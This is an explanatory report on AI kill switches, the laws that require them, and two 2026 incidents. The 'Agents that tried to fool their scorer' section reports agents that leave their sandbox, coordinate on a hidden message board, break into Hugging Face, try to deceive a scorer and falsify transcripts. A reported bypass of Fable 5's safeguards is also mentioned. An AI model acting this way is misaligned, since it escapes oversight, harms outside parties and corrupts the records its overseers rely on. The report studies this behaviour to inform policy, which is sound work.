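On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted organisations and had fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

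Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) criticizes the letter for giving no specific details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

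The stop was wider than its cause. It cut off Americans too, though the order concerned foreigners, and it removed two whole models over one reported way around the safeguards. It is harder to say whether it was a false trip, because the government published no specific finding and Anthropic had an interest in making the danger look small.

Anthropic eventually adopted a much narrower remedy, training a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the filter, and access returned in stages between 26 June and 1 July. On 12 June, Anthropic had neither this filter nor a way to check users' nationality, so the quickest way to comply was to cut off access for everyone. An organisation that wants a narrower option in an emergency has to build it beforehand. Customers could still use Anthropic's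 other models during the shutdown.

### Agents that tried to fool their scorer

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents meant to work alone and offline found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

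The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many had tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they got it. So they looked for ways to mislead the scorer and alter the records of their actions. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

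OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so the agents gained nothing from their extensive efforts to get past a check that didn't exist. This matters for a benefit condition, because a hospital might expect an agent to game its score only where doing so would raise the score.

Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks, because the results would help the others. The earlier calculation of when an agent benefits from inflating a score assumed that the agent values only its own operation. The threat of losing its licence might not deter an agent that acts for a group. If several hospitals compared their agents' scores to spot suspicious ones, agents that could communicate might also spoil the comparison.

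The hospital can protect itself most directly by keeping the evidence of benefit where the agent cannot alter it. OpenAI lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes, and found that an earlier training run had rewarded some agents for getting around their restrictions. The hospital could let a scheduling agent get its second chance by reporting that it cannot meet the minimum.

The incident is weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary work, because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack and a research model it never intended to release did most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. The agents were not facing shutdown, so the incident shows gaming and tampering to win a score, rather than the resistance to a stop order seen in the controlled experiments.

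Staff missed several chances to stop the tests. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alarm. The engineers at the Saudi petrochemical plant had also restarted too soon, while the attackers were still inside the plant's network.

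### Narrow and broad stops

Hugging Face controlled its own computers, so it could act without knowing where the attack came from. Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from chips and power supplies, through networks, to the software that lets an agent act. The organisation with technical control at each level may not be the one that developed the AI.

A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many. The narrowest stop for the hospital is to have the schedule database reject the agent's changes. If the company running the underlying model cut off access to it instead, all 200 hospitals in the earlier example would lose their agents. Shutting down the company's data centre would also affect customers with no connection to hospitals.

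A narrow stop can leave work running elsewhere, and no stop can recall a message someone has already read. Perez therefore suggests delaying certain actions before they become irreversible, for example by holding a payment before it settles.

How broad a stop should be depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues say that blocking an address or an account may be enough against a malicious customer of a commercial service, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once. Whoever orders the stop has to find the source of the problem, choose the least disruptive stop that will end it, reach the organisation that can carry it out, and check that it worked. If these steps are first considered during an incident, the stop may come too late or be far too broad.

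### What existing laws require

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping it possible. These are the EU AI Act, two laws each from China and South Korea, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian requirement applies only when a customer modifies an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The provider must then revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours.

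Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws apply to an AI system while it is running. The table compares them with a US House of Representatives bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Rule | Who can order or carry out a stop | On what evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing a high-risk system, and the organisation using it | For the organisation, its own reason to think that the system presents a risk | Law since 2024, taking effect in stages |
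| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or provider, and state agencies | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident, such as loss of control | Bill, not enacted |

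The EU Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define that state. For the scheduling agent, keeping the last approved schedule in force might count. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, in many cases to December 2027.)

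An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. The provider writes those instructions, and Perez points out that the user has no independent way to find risks that the instructions omit. National authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled, and the Commission can do the same with a general-purpose model, but they may not operate the stop button themselves.

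A US bill would let a public official order AI developers to restrict or shut down a model. Developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, end access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the government could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Developers that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

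A company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but the stop would remain in force in the meantime. The bill was in committee in mid-September, Perez listed it as not enacted in early October, and Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal in November.

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of an AI kill switch. The wording suggests that the order starts work on a switch but does not yet provide one.

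### After the stop

Lawmakers have paid much less attention to the people who depend on a stopped system. Perez found nothing in the AI rules that requires hospitals, banks or utilities to keep a minimum service going, and proposes creating such a duty. The US bill would have the government consider requiring a switch to a backup system or an earlier version. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

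None of the forty instruments specifies who may let a stopped system resume, or what evidence they would need. The US bill sets no time limit on a stop and no conditions for a restart. One failed Californian bill did include a restart rule. If a chatbot user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stay silent until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do.

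Perez proposes that emergency stop orders expire after a short period unless the government shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for restarting. These rules would guard against a stop that continues only because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it. But if the government missed the deadline to renew an order, a system that was still dangerous could start again.

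### Should governments require a kill switch?

The best argument for a mandate is that companies have little reason to use their own switches. Michael Vermeer of RAND makes this point in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, noting that a shutdown hurts a company's competitive position and disrupts its operations. He thinks cutting off a system locally is technically trivial and would have been enough for the incidents so far. The July incident supports his view, since OpenAI controlled the tests and its staff had an alarm, but they let the agents continue. A law that required companies to stop under defined conditions might have changed that decision, but a law that required only a working switch would not have.

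In the June episode, the US government had no law designed for stopping an AI model, so it used export controls, which govern access to a technology. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a choice between slowing a system and shutting it down, which would at least allow a more limited response.

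Critics doubt that a single switch would work. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute tells Hall that AI systems are too interconnected for the idea to make sense, and Vermeer thinks a worldwide stop would be almost impossible. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a switch, what it would turn off or when its use would be justified. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, warns in Hall's article that officials might have to decide before they know what is happening. Power over a switch could also be misused or stolen, as could the signing keys for chip licences.

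These are good reasons to limit the power and plan its use, but most of them also apply to improvised stops. A more specific weakness of the US bill is that it generally applies only after an incident. It might also not have covered the unreleased model behind the July attack, because its revenue threshold concerns models that earn money. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so it did not require a kill switch either.

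### Does any law require proof of benefit?

The seven binding instruments are triggered by danger, illegal content or a breach of the rules. None makes an AI system stop because nobody has shown that it is doing good. Researchers have proposed chip licences that would expire unless renewed, but the design does not require whoever renews them to ask whether the AI is doing good.

The closest match in Perez's survey is a company policy, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for its purpose, the developer must stop promoting it for that use, fix the problem or discontinue the system. The policy covers usefulness as well as danger, but it is voluntary, and it places the burden of proof on showing that a system is unfit, so the system can continue while evidence is missing or inconclusive.

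Perez left out laws that regulate existing activities that now use AI, so a law for a particular industry could still contain a benefit condition. German health insurance has something close to one. A new medical app can provisionally join the list of apps that public insurers pay for, usually for a year. If its maker doesn't show in that time that it benefits patients, the app loses its public funding but may still operate. A government could apply the same idea to AI in public hospitals without giving anyone the power to switch it off.
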